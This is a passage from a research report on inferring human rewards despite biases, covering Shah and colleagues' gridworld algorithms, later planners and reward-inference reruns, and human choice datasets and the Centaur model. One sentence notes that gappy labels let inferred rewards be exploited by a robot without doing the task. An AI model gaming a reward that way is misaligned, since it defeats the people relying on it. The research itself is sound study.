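Training can move the weights in step 2 away from the true probabilities. With 0.86 on the right-hand square and 0.02 on the other two, the network would plan like an overconfident person who hardly expects to slip. Shah explained to Filan that the network learns one distorted account of how moves work and uses it everywhere, rather than learning a rule for distorting whichever account is true. A single account was enough for the gridworlds, where moves worked the same way in every task, but it would not capture someone whose false beliefs changed with the situation.

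The network could not reproduce value iteration exactly in these experiments. Tamar and colleagues increased the number of repetitions with the size of the grid, so that information about the goal could reach every square. Shah and colleagues used 10 repetitions on a 14×14 grid, so a reward much more than ten steps away could not affect the network's choice. They also added a layer that processes the rewards before planning begins. Shah had worked out by hand which weights would give optimal policies, and found that the original design could not express those policies on these grids. With the extra layer it could, and training also went much better. Shah did not use the handmade weights, because they produced the right actions but apparently gave the wrong Q-values, and so would have predicted action probabilities badly.

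The learner measures its error by *cross-entropy loss*. For each state, this is

−Σ π(a | s) · ln f(a | s), with the sum running over every action a

where π is the person's policy and f is the network's prediction. If the person always goes right and the network gives that move a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the network gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The learner adds up the losses over all states and tasks. Calling the total L, and writing W, R and Π for the lists of world models, reward functions and observed policies, Shah and colleagues define three operations:

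- *Train-Planner* holds the rewards R fixed and looks for the weights θ that minimise L(f(W, R), Π).
- *Train-Reward* holds the weights θ fixed and looks for the rewards R that minimise the same loss.
- *Train-Jointly* adjusts θ and R together.

Train-Reward is unusual because it runs gradient descent on the network's input. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they look for the picture that most strongly activates part of the network. Train-Reward searches for the rewards that would make this planner behave as the person did.

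### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 uses Assumptions 1 and 2b:

1. Run Train-Planner on the known-reward tasks, so that the network learns how the person gets from rewards to actions.
2. Freeze the network and run Train-Reward on the other tasks.

In the experiments, the learner had 7,000 policies with known rewards for the first step and 1,000 policies for the second, whose rewards it had to infer. Any bias the network picks up in the first step carries over to the second, where the learner can correct for it. If the person plans differently in the 1,000 tasks, the learner applies the wrong correction and cannot revise it, because the network is frozen.

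Algorithm 2 uses Assumptions 1 and 2a:

1. Generate random tasks with random rewards, and compute optimal policies for them by ordinary value iteration.
2. Run Train-Planner on these simulated tasks, so that the network imitates an optimal agent.
3. Run Train-Reward on the person's real behaviour, using that network.
4. Run Train-Jointly on the person's behaviour, starting from the weights and rewards of steps 2 and 3.

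The learner had 8,000 of the person's policies, without knowing the rewards for any of them, and simulated another 7,000 from an optimal agent. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing an anonymous draft, called the approach "a promising first try". They described a planner that starts out noisily rational, whereas the published algorithm starts with an optimal one.

By the end of step 3, Algorithm 2 has only done standard IRL. It has explained all the behaviour, including mistakes, as the choices of a near-perfect planner with suitable rewards. The planner can learn biases only in step 4. If odd rewards already reproduce some behaviour, the error there is as low as it can go, so gradient descent barely changes the planner. The planner therefore learns a mistake only to the extent that no reward function would let the optimal planner reproduce it.

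### From assumptions to code

Shah told Filan that it was not clear how to define "the same planner" formally. If a planner can have instructions such as "in this environment do this, in that environment do that", any collection of planners counts as one planner. Shah meant a reasonably simple planner, which the code represented as a single network for all tasks. Neural networks tend to favour simple functions, and Shah and colleagues added a small *L2 penalty*, proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

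Shah and colleagues put no penalty on the rewards. This is a gap, because the argument from many tasks requires the rewards to be simple. The only restriction in the code is that a reward may depend on the square but not on the action. That excludes the original greedy pair, which rewards actions, but a similar pair is still possible, because a planner that looks one step ahead will follow most routes if the rewards rise steadily along them.

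The L2 penalty doesn't rule out the negated pair either. The network's first layer multiplies the rewards by weights. Changing the sign of those weights and of every reward leaves the network's output unchanged, and the penalty also stays the same because squaring removes the sign. When Shah republished Armstrong's post, an introductory note described the proof about Kolmogorov complexity as only suggestive for the penalties used in machine learning, but the conclusion holds exactly for the negated pair and this penalty.

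That leaves near-optimality to do the work, and in the code it is only a starting point for gradient descent. Filan objected that the strength of such an assumption depends on details like the number of training steps and their size. With very little training the planner stays optimal, and with a great deal it may end up far from where it started. Filan suggested penalising distance from the optimal planner's weights instead, which would mean minimising

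L + λ · ‖θ − θ_opt‖²

where θ_opt stands for those weights and λ sets the price of moving away from them. Shah said that starting from an optimal planner had simply been the first idea to come up and had seemed to work, and agreed that the penalty looked better and easier to control. It would also break the tie between the sensible pair and its negation, since changing the sign of the weights takes them a long way from θ_opt.

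It is still unclear why the starting point is enough. A planner that minimises reward differs from one that maximises it only by a sign, yet Shah reports that gradient descent did not go from one to the other, and has no compelling explanation. Part of the reason may be that, to change sign, the network's response to rewards would have to pass through zero, where its predictions would not depend on the rewards and would be poor. The inferred rewards of all 8,000 tasks would also have to change sign along with it. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the error, so it is unlikely to get past that point. If this is right, Algorithm 2 avoids the negated pair because of the way it searches, since the loss does not favour the sensible pair.

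Distance between weights is an odd measure of rationality, since a small change in a few weights can ruin a plan and a large change can leave it intact. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead require the person's total reward to be within a declared amount, ε, of the best possible total. Each such requirement is a linear constraint on the reward function. With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every constraint.

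Under this definition, assuming near-optimality in a single task does not always distinguish a reward function from its negative. In the three-state example of the late paper, the student falls 0.4 short of the best possible total under both the ordinary rewards and their negative, so no choice of ε keeps the ordinary rewards and excludes the negative. A bound can separate them only if the person earns more than the midpoint between the worst and best possible totals. The student probably does this in most other tasks, and if the planner is the same in every task, those tasks also determine the sign of the rewards for the late paper.

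Even a correct bound leaves some useless candidate reward functions. If every state and action has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to exclude reward functions of that kind. The learner also cannot work out ε, so somebody has to specify how far short of optimal each demonstrator falls. A figure that is too low can exclude the true reward function.

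## What the gridworld experiments found

Shah and colleagues tested the two algorithms on simulated people because they needed to know the true rewards to score the results. They expected that learning an unknown bias would work better than assuming a somewhat wrong model of the person.

Each task was a random 14×14 grid. At least half of the squares were open and the rest were walls, and seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Each algorithm received 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies. A policy gives the demonstrator's choice on every open square of one grid, for a total of at least 784,000 choices. Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids. Shah and colleagues ran each experiment 10 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

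The experiments used twelve demonstrators. Six always took the action their planner rated highest. One of these planned optimally, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident or underconfident. The remaining six had the same planners but chose with Boltzmann noise, so the noisy naive discounter gave in to temptation and also made random slips.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by finding an optimal plan for it and measuring how much true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A plan that ends on a penalty square can score below zero. Shah told Filan that the rewards were roughly symmetric around zero, so a random guess should score about zero on average.

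For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person, froze it, and used it to infer rewards whatever biases the demonstrator actually had. All the methods therefore share the defects of an approximate planner, so the comparison shows what learning the planner adds.

| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
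| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assume Boltzmann rational | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimality) | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Shah and colleagues give the overall averages. The last two columns are averages computed from their scores for each demonstrator.

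Both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions overall, as Shah and colleagues had expected. But each fixed assumption does badly mainly on the demonstrators whose noise it gets wrong. Someone who knew whether each demonstrator was noisy, but nothing about their biases, could pick the matching assumption every time and average 85.7, compared with 86.4 for Algorithm 2. Most of Algorithm 2's gain therefore comes from performing well without knowing whether the demonstrator is noisy, and very little comes from learning biases.

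The effect of Algorithm 2's last step, joint training, confirms this. Before that step, the algorithm is the same as assuming optimality. Joint training raises the average score for the six demonstrators without noise by 0.4 points, while most of the individual scores have margins of about a point either way. It raises the score for the unbiased demonstrator with noise from 8.5 to 91.3. A planner trained only on perfect choices is a poor model of a demonstrator who takes each available action some of the time, and joint training lets the planner learn this behaviour.

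### Where an algorithm did learn a bias

The noisy discounters are the exception. Algorithm 1 scored 98.5 for the naive discounter and 98.8 for the sophisticated one, its best results for any demonstrator, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 under the Boltzmann assumption.

The two noisy discounters account for almost all of Algorithm 1's advantage. Its lead over the matching fixed assumption totals 46.1 points across all twelve demonstrators, and 45.5 of those points come from these two. Its gains and losses on the other ten nearly cancel out.

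Known rewards made the difference. Algorithm 2 was given the same kind of behaviour without the rewards and scored 75.8 and 77.0, about the same as the Boltzmann assumption. Its planner changes only where odd rewards cannot explain the behaviour, and if someone keeps stopping at a small reward, that is easy to explain by inferring that the reward is larger.

Part of Algorithm 1's gain here may still come from learning how noisy the choices are. Hyperbolic discounting changes the gap between the values of two actions, and in the Boltzmann formula that gap determines how random the choices look. A network trained on noisy discounters would learn the right amount of randomness along with the bias, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

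Algorithm 1 did worse for the overconfident demonstrator than simply assuming optimality, scoring 82.1 against 87.5. With noise it scored 79.2, against 84.1 for the Boltzmann assumption. Overconfidence should have been an easier bias to learn, since Shah told Filan that over- and underconfidence were the biases the network was most likely to be able to express. A planner that can express a bias and thousands of tasks with known rewards to learn it from were not enough to improve the inferred rewards.

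Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 2 was 0.7 points better than Algorithm 1 on average, excluding the two noisy discounters. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefits from starting with an optimal planner, because most of the demonstrators are close to optimal, while Algorithm 1 has to learn to plan from scratch.

Small choices about training also mattered. Shah and colleagues tried a version of Algorithm 2 that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn instead of together. It scored slightly lower overall, at 85.0, but higher on the noisy discounters, at 82.5 and 80.1. Filan worried that the strength of the near-optimality assumption depends on the details of gradient descent, and this worry seems justified.

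### Accurate predictions from worthless rewards

When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point from Algorithm 2, its score fell to 2.6, about the same as with random rewards. The algorithm still used the same-planner assumption, but that assumption alone didn't help.

Their table gives this method the same score, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators. Twelve separate measurements are unlikely to match exactly, so the table may contain an error. The conclusion doesn't depend on this score, because the version that adjusts the planner and rewards in turn also failed without the starting point, scoring between −8.7 and −0.8.

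Shah and colleagues then tested how well each method predicted behaviour. They moved the walls, left the rewards where they were, and checked how often the inferred planner and rewards together gave the demonstrator's action. The results for the optimal demonstrator were:

| Method | Actions predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |
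| Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume optimal | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rational | 59.8% | 73.9% |

High accuracy is hard to reach on this test because several actions are often equally good. But the method whose rewards were nearly worthless predicted best for all twelve demonstrators.

Nothing in the network's training gave the reward numbers their ordinary meaning. The planner and the rewards only had to produce the right actions together, so the network could use the rewards to encode where the demonstrator was going in a way specific to that planner. The encoding seems to contain real information, since the predictions were still accurate after the walls moved. But a perfect planner that treats those numbers as rewards does no better than chance. The simplest encoding of this kind is the negated pair, which combines a planner that minimises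 reward with rewards of the opposite sign.

Prediction accuracy can also fail to reveal a smaller error in the inferred rewards. For the noisy naive discounter, Algorithm 1 predicted 60.4% of actions, Algorithm 2 predicted 60.5% and the Boltzmann assumption 59.8%, but the rewards Algorithm 1 inferred were worth over 20 points more than those from either of the other methods.

This is a problem for using such methods on real people. Researchers can check the rewards inferred for a simulated person against the true ones, but for a real person they usually have only behaviour to check against. In this experiment, the method that predicted behaviour best inferred nearly useless rewards, so good prediction is no evidence that a learner has separated goals from mistakes correctly.

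### What the approximate planner cost

A neural network that imitates planning makes errors of its own. To measure their effect, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with *soft value iteration*. Ordinary value iteration takes the highest value among the available actions. The soft version takes the logarithm of the sum of the values' exponentials, which is close to the highest value but changes smoothly. For actions worth 5 and 1, it gives 5.02. The program can therefore run gradient descent through an almost exact planner.

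With this planner and the optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. Algorithm 2 earned 88.5% with joint training, which is how the paper defines it. The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the table lists that figure for the version that adjusts planner and rewards in turn. Using the network instead of this planner therefore lowered the result by about 10 or 11 percentage points.

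Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. Learning the planner could work better than making a wrong assumption about it, but the loss from using a network "dwarfed" the benefit. They concluded that for the foreseeable future a program would need some knowledge of specific human biases as well as flexible learning from data.

The scores for the six demonstrators without noise support this conclusion. The exact planner averaged 95.8 (again computed from the individual scores), about 9 points more than either algorithm, even though it did not account for bias and five of the six demonstrators were biased.

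The exact planner did much worse on the noisy demonstrators, averaging 48.1. For the unbiased noisy demonstrator it scored 8.7, almost the same as the network that assumed optimality. It evidently allowed too little for random mistakes. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9, well below both learning algorithms. A fair test of the verdict would have used an exact Boltzmann-rational planner on the noisy demonstrators, but the paper reports no such result. Shah told Filan that someone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would not need the network and would do better without it. He is probably right, but on the noisy discounters an exact Boltzmann-rational planner would have to beat the network by more than 20 points to match Algorithm 1.

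### Better planners since 2019

Shah and colleagues wrote that their algorithms would improve as differentiable planners did. Those planners have improved a great deal.

Value iteration networks used to fail on long routes, because a distant goal needs many layers and training becomes unstable as layers are added. Three later papers attack this problem in different ways:

- Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, compute the gradient from the equation that the finished values satisfy, so they do not have to work back through every repetition. The cost of that calculation no longer grows with the length of the plan.
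- Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, add connections that skip layers, which makes it possible to train networks with hundreds of them.
- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, reach 5,000 layers. During training they also score the answers of earlier layers on tasks that need only a few steps.

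The 5,000-layer network solved nearly all 100×100 mazes with shortest routes of up to 1,200 steps, and 89% of those with routes of 1,200 to 1,800 steps. The original design solved 45% of the mazes with routes of up to 600 steps and none of the longer ones. Even in 15×15 mazes, about the size of Shah and colleagues' grids, the original design solved none with a shortest route longer than 30 steps.

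Wang and colleagues made another change that matters more for biases. The original network uses the same model of how moves work for every square, so it cannot represent the difference between stepping into open space and stepping into a wall. Their network uses the map to compute a separate model for each square. A network like this could in principle represent someone who is overconfident near danger and careful elsewhere.

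But all of this work is about reaching goals. Wang and colleagues train their network on shortest routes to a goal marked on the map, and their training method requires the length of each route. They do not simulate biased people or run the network backwards to infer rewards. A learner given only a biased person's behaviour has no marked goal and no shortest route to measure. Algorithm 2 could still train such a network on its simulated optimal agent, for which the goal and the shortest route are both available.

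Better planners should recover much of the 10 or 11 points lost to approximation. They will not resolve the ambiguity between goals and mistakes, and may make it worse, because a more flexible planner can fit the same behaviour with more reward functions. Resolving the ambiguity would then depend even more on the optimal starting point or the known rewards.

### A rerun that left the planner out

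In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) repeated the gridworld experiments with the original code and 30 runs instead of 10. They added a method that uses a neural network with no planner or other built-in knowledge of planning. The network takes a policy and outputs a reward for every square, which it learns to do from examples where both are known.

For all twelve demonstrators, this network recovered close to the maximum reward and matched or beat Algorithm 1. Both methods had the same 7,000 tasks with known rewards, of which the network used 5,000 for training and 2,000 for choosing its best version. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy twice, first when it approximates the demonstrator's planner and again when it uses that approximation to search for rewards.

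In the rerun, a network with the same supervision as Algorithm 1 recovered the rewards of overconfident demonstrators almost completely. The demonstrators' behaviour therefore contained enough information about their rewards, and Algorithm 1's 2019 scores were disappointing because it failed to extract that information.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried the approach with a simulated robot arm, where the behaviour could be much stranger. In one test, the arm reached for the mirror image of the true goal. The learner could still infer the goal because it had seen many examples of where the arm pointed, paired with the true goal. In another test, the arm only gestured towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated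 the gestures made no progress.

They prove that, with enough examples and a suitable network, the inferred rewards approach the average of all reward functions that fit the behaviour, weighted by their probability. No method can do better on average with the same evidence. The proof requires the new behaviour to come from the same source as the examples, so it relies on a version of the same-planner assumption. It also requires known rewards, which in these experiments came from the simulator. In the 2026 conference version, Schwarzer and colleagues still present the method as one for data sets that pair behaviour with known rewards.

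The number of examples matters too. For reaching tasks, cutting the training data from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100 each lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.50, where 1 means being at the goal. For picking up and placing an object, the same cut lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without doing the task.

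The method therefore strengthens the case for using known rewards, but doesn't help a learner that has only observed behaviour. It also doesn't produce a planner. It can infer what a person wants despite their biases, but it doesn't describe those biases separately.

### How hard the test was

Without noise, ignoring four of the five biases lowered the score by at most 2 percentage points, so learning them could improve it very little. The exact planner's scores show this, because it ignored bias and made few errors of its own. It earned 98.1% of the maximum with the optimal demonstrator, and between 96.1% and 98.9% with the naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident ones.

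Shah and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the best plan on these grids is usually to go to the square with the highest reward and stay there. A biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals which one it is, and a learner that identifies it will score well even if it gets most of the other rewards wrong. Shah added in the interview that other rewards matter somewhat, since it can be worth collecting one on the way or settling for a smaller one nearby.

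Myopia lowered scores more. The exact planner scored 87.5 with the myopic demonstrator, which heads for nearby rewards and often never reaches the best square. Without noise, none of the learning methods scored higher.

A harder test would use tasks in which a bias hides the most important part of what the person wants. The example of the student's late paper at the start of this report is closer to this, because the student's behaviour doesn't directly show when they wanted to finish.

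The program also learned from what an agent would do on every square of 8,000 grids, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that data sets of this size would be hard to collect from people. Later researchers have worked with human data by assuming much more about the planner. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer people's goals together with one limit, the amount of computation they spend on a decision. Their models did at least as well as Boltzmann models at tasks such as predicting the next move in human chess games, and the inferred limits correlated with the players' skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the number of steps people look ahead vary between situations, but assumes that they pursue the same rewards throughout. Both take the middle ground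 that Shah and colleagues recommended.

### Shah's later judgement

Shah had begun the project thinking that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the main task was to give it the right one. By the 2020 interview, Shah no longer accepted that argument and was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. Shah still expected AI systems to infer what people want, but mostly by asking questions, reading and checking their plans with the people concerned. They would also learn a little from watching behaviour, and would have to account for human biases at some point.

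Shah had also become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. It gives every action a reasonable probability and makes better actions more likely, which Shah thought a useful model of a person has to do. Shah accepted that it would still treat a systematic mistake as a preference.

Skalse and Abate cite the study as evidence that learning a model of behaviour from data has significant practical difficulties. That is a fair reading of the 2019 results, but the rerun suggests that many of the difficulties came from the planner network and that some methods with known rewards would avoid them.

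Neither the original experiments nor the rerun tested the assumption that a demonstrator uses the same planner in every task, because the researchers programmed each simulated demonstrator to do so.

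## Do people make the same mistakes across tasks? Evidence from choices between gambles

Choices between gambles are a convenient place to start testing whether real people plan the same way across tasks. The experimenter sets every payoff and probability, so if people want only money, a learner already has the rewards and can fit the planner directly, as in the first step of Algorithm 1.

### Nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles

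The choices13k data set, presented in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), has more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 pairs of gambles. The largest earlier data set had fewer than 300 pairs, and influential papers on risky choice used a few dozen. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared theories of choice on 9,831 of the choices13k pairs, training each model on about 9,000 and testing it on the rest.

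The simpler theories give each gamble a value V. If a gamble pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ, then:

- Expected value: V = Σ xᵢ · pᵢ
- Expected utility: V = Σ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ
- Prospect theory: V = Σ u(xᵢ) · g(pᵢ)

Here u is how much a payoff is worth to the person and g is how much weight they give a probability. Economists and psychologists had proposed many formulas for u and g. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to find the best curves, which looked much like theirs but predicted people's choices better. Each extra dollar added less value than the one before, and people overweighted medium-to-low probabilities.

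A less constrained type of model can use any function to compute V, as long as it evaluates each gamble separately. The least constrained type, the *context-dependent* network, takes both gambles as input and directly predicts the share of people who will choose each.

| Model | Pairs where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learnt curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learnt curves | 82.33% |
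| Context-dependent network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

The context-dependent network predicted best, and giving the model both gambles as input improved its predictions more than any other step. People therefore seem to value a gamble differently depending on the alternative. Still, the best model in the table beats the simplest by only 3.4 percentage points, and one simple rule already predicts most majority choices correctly.

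Peterson and colleagues built the *mixture of theories* model to try to explain what the network had learned. It has two curves for payoffs, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight. It also has two for probabilities, one that leaves them unchanged and one that inflates small ones. How much the model uses each curve depends on both gambles in the pair. The highest and lowest payoffs and the spread of payoffs best predicted which payoff curve it used. When one gamble is plainly better than the other, the model predicts a fixed rate of wrong choices without using the curves.

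### One planner or several?

These results support the same-planner assumption only in a loose form. A single small network predicted choices on pairs of gambles it had never seen, so something carries over between tasks, but it isn't a fixed set of biases. On average, people show loss aversion in some problems and hardly any in others. A learner trained only on problems where people show loss aversion would learn that bias, hold it fixed, and then correct for it in problems where people show hardly any.

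The assumption still holds if we count the rule for switching between curves as part of the planner, but the learner then needs enough data to learn that rule too. With as few problems as earlier experiments had, theories written by people predicted better than the networks did. The networks predicted better only as the data grew.

Results from strategic games are similar. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network again predicted decisions better than the leading theories. People seem to have reasoned more steps ahead about their opponent in some games than in others.

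The choices13k dataset mostly records the share of people who chose each gamble. If some people are always loss-averse and others never are, the pooled shares can make it look as if everyone values a gamble differently depending on the alternative. Peterson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by finding similar results for individual participants in a second set of 1,000 problems. When they tuned the mixture model to individuals, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. Pooling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the model's advantage for individuals is small.

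### Online workers and laboratory students

A planner learnt from one group of people may not fit another. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared choices13k with CPC15, a laboratory data set from 446 participants at two Israeli universities, who each made 750 choices and earned about 45 shekels on average. The choices13k participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each faced 20 pairs of gambles and received $0.75 plus a bonus from one randomly chosen decision.

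Thomas and colleagues trained networks on one data set and tested them on the other. They also used CPC18, a later study with new problems, run at the same universities. The table shows the networks' typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting the share of choices on test problems, in percentage points.

| Network | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CPC15 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
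| Trained on choices13k | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Trained on CPC15, with noise added | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The laboratory network did almost as well on the later laboratory study as on its own test problems, which is good evidence that a planner can transfer to new problems in the same setting. Its error more than doubled on the online workers' choices. In the other direction, from online workers to the laboratory, part of the difference comes from training, because the laboratory network was first trained on simulated choices from an older psychological model. With the same initial training, the choices13k network's error on CPC15 fell to 12 points, still well above 7.

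The two networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better. The extreme case is *stochastic dominance*, where one gamble has at least as high a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. In nearly all such pairs, 84% to 100% of the laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of the online workers.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers had the same biases as the students but chose more randomly. They adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that 27.6% of the workers guessed. For the rest, who they assumed chose less reliably than the students, they multiplied the logarithm of the odds by 0.62, which has the same effect as lowering β in the Boltzmann formula. If 95% of students would choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts that about 76% of workers would. Its error on choices13k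 was 12 points, close to that of a network trained on that dataset.

This explanation, if right, is fairly good news for the same-planner assumption, because a learner could keep the biases and re-estimate only the noise in each setting. But Thomas and colleagues chose the two noise values to fit choices13k, so the model explains the gap only after the fact. Also, no one took part in both studies, so the comparison cannot show that any one person plans the same way in a laboratory and at home.

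### From gambles to 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested transfer across a much wider range of tasks. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

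In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Binz and colleagues then tested it on new experiments. The table converts their scores into the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story (flying carpets, not spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
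| Familiar kind of task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

The specialised model in the middle row used settings from a two-option task, and it did little better than guessing when there were three options. Centaur handled the change much better.

Critics questioned how Centaur does this. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in each person's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur did not follow it and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two of the four tasks.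 But it predicted best with the original text, so it must also have used some information besides the choices.

Centaur predicts people who never saw the absurd instruction, so ignoring it isn't a serious fault. Its reliance on earlier choices matters more here. Unlike a planner, Centaur is also given what the person has already done in the new task, so its success there doesn't show that it learnt a planner from other tasks and applied it to this one.

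Removing that help is a better test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People switch after several trials, but some runs of Centaur never did. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations and found human-like exploration in a two-option task. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but measured how choices changed with the number of trials left, and did not find the human pattern.

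Oh and Gobet (2026) answer part of the criticism in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the contents of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders but kept the choices. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learnt and did worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the models' success, although the unfamiliar placeholders may have caused some of the loss.

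Oh and Gobet found that on familiar experiments, all fourteen models beat the best language model that had no training on Psych-101, but on eighteen new experiments, only three did. Many of the fourteen were much smaller than that model, which made it harder to beat, but Oh and Gobet conclude that the range of experiments in the training data limits what these models can do.

The same-planner assumption therefore has good support for new problems of the same kind in the same setting. It may also hold across settings once the learner allows for different amounts of noise. The evidence that it holds for new kinds of task is weak.

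### What a known reward leaves out

All the gamble studies paid in money, which is not the same as reward, so the theories need the curve u. Paying in lottery tickets instead, as Filan suggested to Shah, would make that curve unnecessary.

But a ticket gives a small probability of winning, and people don't seem to weigh probabilities evenly. Someone who overweights small probabilities may value the first ticket more than the fifty-first. A learner that uses expected utility as the standard can classify this as a bias in the planner. That standard is a normative assumption, and a person who enjoys having a chance to win might reject it.

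The payoffs on the tickets also leave out other things participants want, such as time. Thomas and colleagues' model treats over a quarter of the online workers as guessing. For someone earning 75 cents and a small bonus, guessing may be a sensible way to finish sooner. So even when the experimenter has set every payoff, it remains unclear whether these guesses are mistakes by people who want the money or deliberate choices by people who want to save time.

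### Which part of a choice is the mistake?

Suppose someone finds $40 for certain as attractive as a 50% chance of $100. Each extra dollar may matter less to them than the one before, so that $40 is worth half as much to them as $100. Or they may value every dollar equally but treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%. Either way, they would choose $45 over the same gamble. That is the right choice for them in the first case but a mistake in the second, because the gamble pays $50 on average.

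If the learner assumes the formula of prospect theory, it can use data on more gambles to separate the payoff curve from the probability curve, but not to determine which curve is an error. One could count only dollars as reward and treat both curves as biases, treat the payoff curve as taste and the probability curve as bias, or treat everything as taste, including the pleasure of hoping to win. All three interpretations would predict exactly the same choices. The gridworld experiments had already shown that a learner can predict accurately and still infer useless rewards, and better data on gambles do not remove that problem.

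Dominated gambles come closest to an exception. Choosing one is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever the shape of u, and this preference is a weak assumption. But Thomas and colleagues attribute these choices largely to noise, so we can learn little about systematic bias from them.

Centaur has the same limitation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it, and Oh and Gobet agree that models of this kind don't explain how people arrive at a choice. Centaur would predict that a student will start late again, but the prediction wouldn't show whether the student regrets starting late.

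### Language models as a source of guesses

A language model might still help by suggesting which biases are plausible, because its training text includes much of what people write about their aims and errors. But the training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to remove some of its knowledge of how people behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that is 3.5 times as large, and found that this training consistently made them worse at predicting people. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the decline was largest in models trained for step-by-step reasoning. A learner could compare a raw model's answer with an assistant's and count the difference as a mistake, but its definition of a mistake would then come from whoever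 trained the assistant.

Binz and colleagues used a reasoning model differently, to propose a rule they could test. Participants in an earlier experiment had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than any of the three strategies in the original study.

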